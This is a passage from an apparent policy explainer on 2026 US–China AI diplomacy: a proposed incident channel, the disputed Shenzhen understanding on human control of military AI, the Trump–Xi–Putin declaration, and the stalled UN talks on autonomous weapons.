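The two governments have to decide what counts as an incident for the channel to work. The analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one at Australia's Medicare portal would fit Triolo's description but perhaps not Chan's. A low threshold would give both governments more practice using the channel but would also make them reveal more about their companies' failures.

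Triolo added that both governments would first need to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents. He also thought the channel would need technical staff. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies had said before the summit that a hotline's usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much each government cared about it.

Officials expected to hold the November exchange at or around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi discussed AI there, but it is unclear whether their officials also held a separate round of the dialogue. The experts who spoke to VOA beforehand had modest expectations. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the realistic goal was to begin a conversation about how each country saw the risks.

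### The Shenzhen understanding

What is known of the presidents' own discussion on 19 November comes mainly from Bessent, who described it on the television channel CNBC the next day. He put the agreement in three ways during the interview, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports all of them:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
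- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These versions would bind the two countries to different things. Suppose a general orders an offensive and sends out drones that choose their own targets. The drones' choices would break the first version, because no person is involved in them, but not the third, because a person launched the operation. Whether they would break the second depends on whether one drone strike counts as a "major military action".

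The third version would require almost nothing new. People launched the American war with Iran, though software helped find many of the targets. Only the first version might have affected how quickly the armed forces approved those targets, and even under that version one officer's brief approval could count as human involvement.

No written statement after the talks included the understanding, according to VOA. China's official news agency, Xinhua, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). This is compatible with Bessent's account, but it is about AI in general and does not mention military decisions.

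Other American statements give Bessent some support. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports Trump saying that he and Xi had agreed to "joint guardrails". American delegates at the weapons talks in Geneva that week also said the two presidents had discussed the need for human control of autonomous weapons. So the subject almost certainly came up, and Xi probably said something that Bessent could fairly describe as agreement. It remains doubtful whether Beijing thinks it has accepted a rule about military operations.

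TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Compliance with even a precise text would be hard to check. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions belong to people, commanders may come to depend on a machine's recommendations under the pressure of war. He said that China's armed forces want AI so they can decide faster than their enemies. This gives them a reason to keep the limits vague, and American forces have the same reason.

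Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States must stay ahead in AI. Three days before the presidents met, his government had announced the new limits on China's access to computing power abroad.

### The declaration by Trump, Xi and Putin

Trump and Xi met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen on the same day, and the three presidents did put their conclusions in writing, in a "Declaration toward Peace". *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* (Lotz, 2026) lists its four parts as UN reform, fuel production, the immunity of state officials and nuclear risk, with no part on AI.

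The presidents reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation but set no date and announced no talks on limiting arsenals. China has always refused three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*.

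The sentence about nuclear war goes back to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985. The leaders of Russia, China, the United States, Britain and France repeated it in January 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month and went on to make nuclear threats, which the statement alone did not prevent. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association called the latest reaffirmation positive but said "we need much more than rhetoric".

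The promised dialogue on nuclear risk could take up AI later, and it would include Russia, which is not part of the US–China talks. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that officials from the three countries would stay in contact. The presidents were thinking about AI that day, but they left it out of the only text they published together.

### Talks on autonomous weapons

The most developed talks are about autonomous weapons and take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. States adopted this treaty in 1980 to ban or restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. They add rules for particular weapons in separate protocols, such as the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017.

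The General Assembly has put pressure on these talks from outside. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023. About the same number of states have voted in favour each year, but the requests they support have become steadily stronger.

| Year | Votes in favour | What the resolution asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | A report on states' views |
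| 2024 | 161 | Talks in New York open to all states |
| 2025 | 156 | A set of elements for an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations" |
| 2026 | 163 | Negotiation of an instrument |

Opposition among the large states has shifted. In 2023 Russia and India voted against the draft resolution and China abstained, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. The 2026 figure comes from an International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) statement quoted by Anews.

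The expert group finished its work on 4 September 2026, when it adopted by consensus a set of elements for a possible instrument. The elements do not commit states to negotiate, and the group left open whether the instrument would be binding. States also removed a good deal from the text to reach consensus. Human Rights Watch (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for cutting references to the design and development of weapons, to ethics, and to whether a weapon is predictable and its actions can be explained and traced. They also narrowed the text from international law in general to humanitarian law.

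The cut to design and development could matter most in practice, because rules on design would give a state something to check before a weapon reaches the battlefield. If rules cover only use, they apply when a commander is already fighting, and evidence of a violation may be hard to find in the weapon's software.

RBC-Ukraine reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the text and also removed a requirement that a person check targets chosen in advance by AI before a strike. If this is accurate, the United States rejected a specific version of human control in September and then announced a vague one in November. The two positions are consistent only if a person can be "involved" without checking the target.

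### The review conference of November 2026

The parties to the convention met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the elements. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, more than 70 states, including 66 parties to the convention, had said by August that they were ready to negotiate from the experts' text.

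That is just over half of the convention's 128 parties, but the parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. If each party independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, the chance that all 128 would accept it would be about 28 per cent. In practice most states follow others, and the result depends on a few military powers.

Russia objected on the first day to the presence of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups. This forced delegates to talk informally instead of in official sessions, according to *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, a report from the aggregator Head Topics. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia deliberately dragged out the talks and did not act in good faith, while the Americans looked for a statement everyone could accept, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*.

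At the conference, which ended on 21 November, states gave the expert group two more years to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus and to recommend whether it should be binding. The conference president said some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

The mandate is a small advance on earlier ones. The 2021 review conference told the experts to develop "possible measures" and gave them ten days of meetings in 2022. Their later mandate was to produce elements of an instrument, and their new one is to produce the instrument itself. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the new mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. But the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted states to reach a binding agreement by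 the end of 2026, and they have not even agreed to negotiate one.

### What each side wants

Russia has long argued that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons and that nobody has shown a need for new rules. It also wants to keep the subject within the convention, where it can block any decision. Russia is willing to propose rules on AI elsewhere. In November 2026 a different committee of the General Assembly approved a Russian resolution on access to AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The resolution warns against a few companies and states monopolising the technology but explicitly excludes military uses, as the Russian news site CNews reports.

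The United States agrees that existing law applies to military AI, but it prefers voluntary standards. Trump says he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle AI, and his representative told the UN Security Council in September that countries should not hand responsibility for AI to international organisations. The American delegation in Geneva proposed a five-year timetable. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch replied that states can agree treaties in 15 months.

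American officials can defend this position without denying the danger. A state that obeys a ban can lose battles to one that secretly breaks it, which is a serious objection to banning a whole class of useful weapons. The objection is less persuasive against a rule that commanders must be able to predict what their own weapons will do, because an army has reasons to want predictable weapons whatever its enemy does.

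China says it is ready to support a new protocol, which puts it formally closer to the treaty's supporters than to the United States. But it has offered to ban only a narrow class of weapons. In a 2022 paper, it described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as lethal ones that, among other things, work without any human control throughout their task and cannot be stopped once they start. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so a protocol on those terms would require China to give up little and might leave most autonomous weapons unrestricted.

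Supporters of a treaty want to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects users cannot predict, and to restrict the rest. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate, arguing that states should act before such weapons become established in military practice. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, gave the same reason: "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy" (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

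Several American allies fall between these positions. South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany, all of which are developing weapons that use AI, argued for a non-binding agreement. France also sought support for an agreement with both binding and non-binding parts. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* also argues that states don't have to choose between a treaty and nothing.

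Supporters could also write a treaty outside the convention, as states did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008, and adopt stronger rules without Russia's consent. But Russia, the United States and China never joined the cluster munitions treaty, and Lithuania, which fears a Russian attack, left it in 2025. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might influence what companies and smaller armies are willing to do, but leave out the states with the most advanced systems.

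### First steps or empty words

This record may be a sign that rivals are getting used to discussing a subject they used to avoid. The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI only in May 2024. Since then their presidents have discussed human control three times, and the subject has widened from the decision to use nuclear weapons to military operations in general. War on the Rocks argues that confidence-building measures can help even when nobody enforces them, because a state that departs from expected behaviour gives its rival an early warning. Such measures also developed slowly during the Cold War, when the hotline took 24 years to lead to permanent centres for exchanging information.

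A sceptic would say that states make these agreements easily because they change nothing. Bessent's remarks support that view, since he presented the understanding and the race as separate matters. The commitments also became weaker between 2024 and 2026, even though their subject became broader. The 2024 agreement was recorded in matching written summaries, while the 2026 one rests on one official's recollection on television. In the wider talks, the United States launched a declaration but later voted against informal discussions.

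The sceptics are right about competition so far. No state has accepted a limit on what it may build, and Washington announced new chip controls and an autonomous warfare command within weeks of its talks with China. But even fierce competitors want to avoid an accidental war, so their rivalry is a weak argument against the incident channel. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who wanted more ambitious agreements, said that September's results may be close to the most the relationship allows, and that dialogue could still help both governments understand the risks.

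If officials staffed a channel, tested its line and used it to report small incidents, they would have experience to draw on in a crisis. There is no public sign yet that the two governments have appointed the staff or agreed on a threshold. War on the Rocks warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself, and the 13 years of talks on autonomous weapons make that warning plausible.

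The Shenzhen understanding would be more credible if China published it in its own words and both governments said which operations count as "major". Neither step would reveal a secret or slow a weapons programme, so competition would not easily explain a refusal. A refusal would suggest that the two governments had agreed on less than Bessent claimed.
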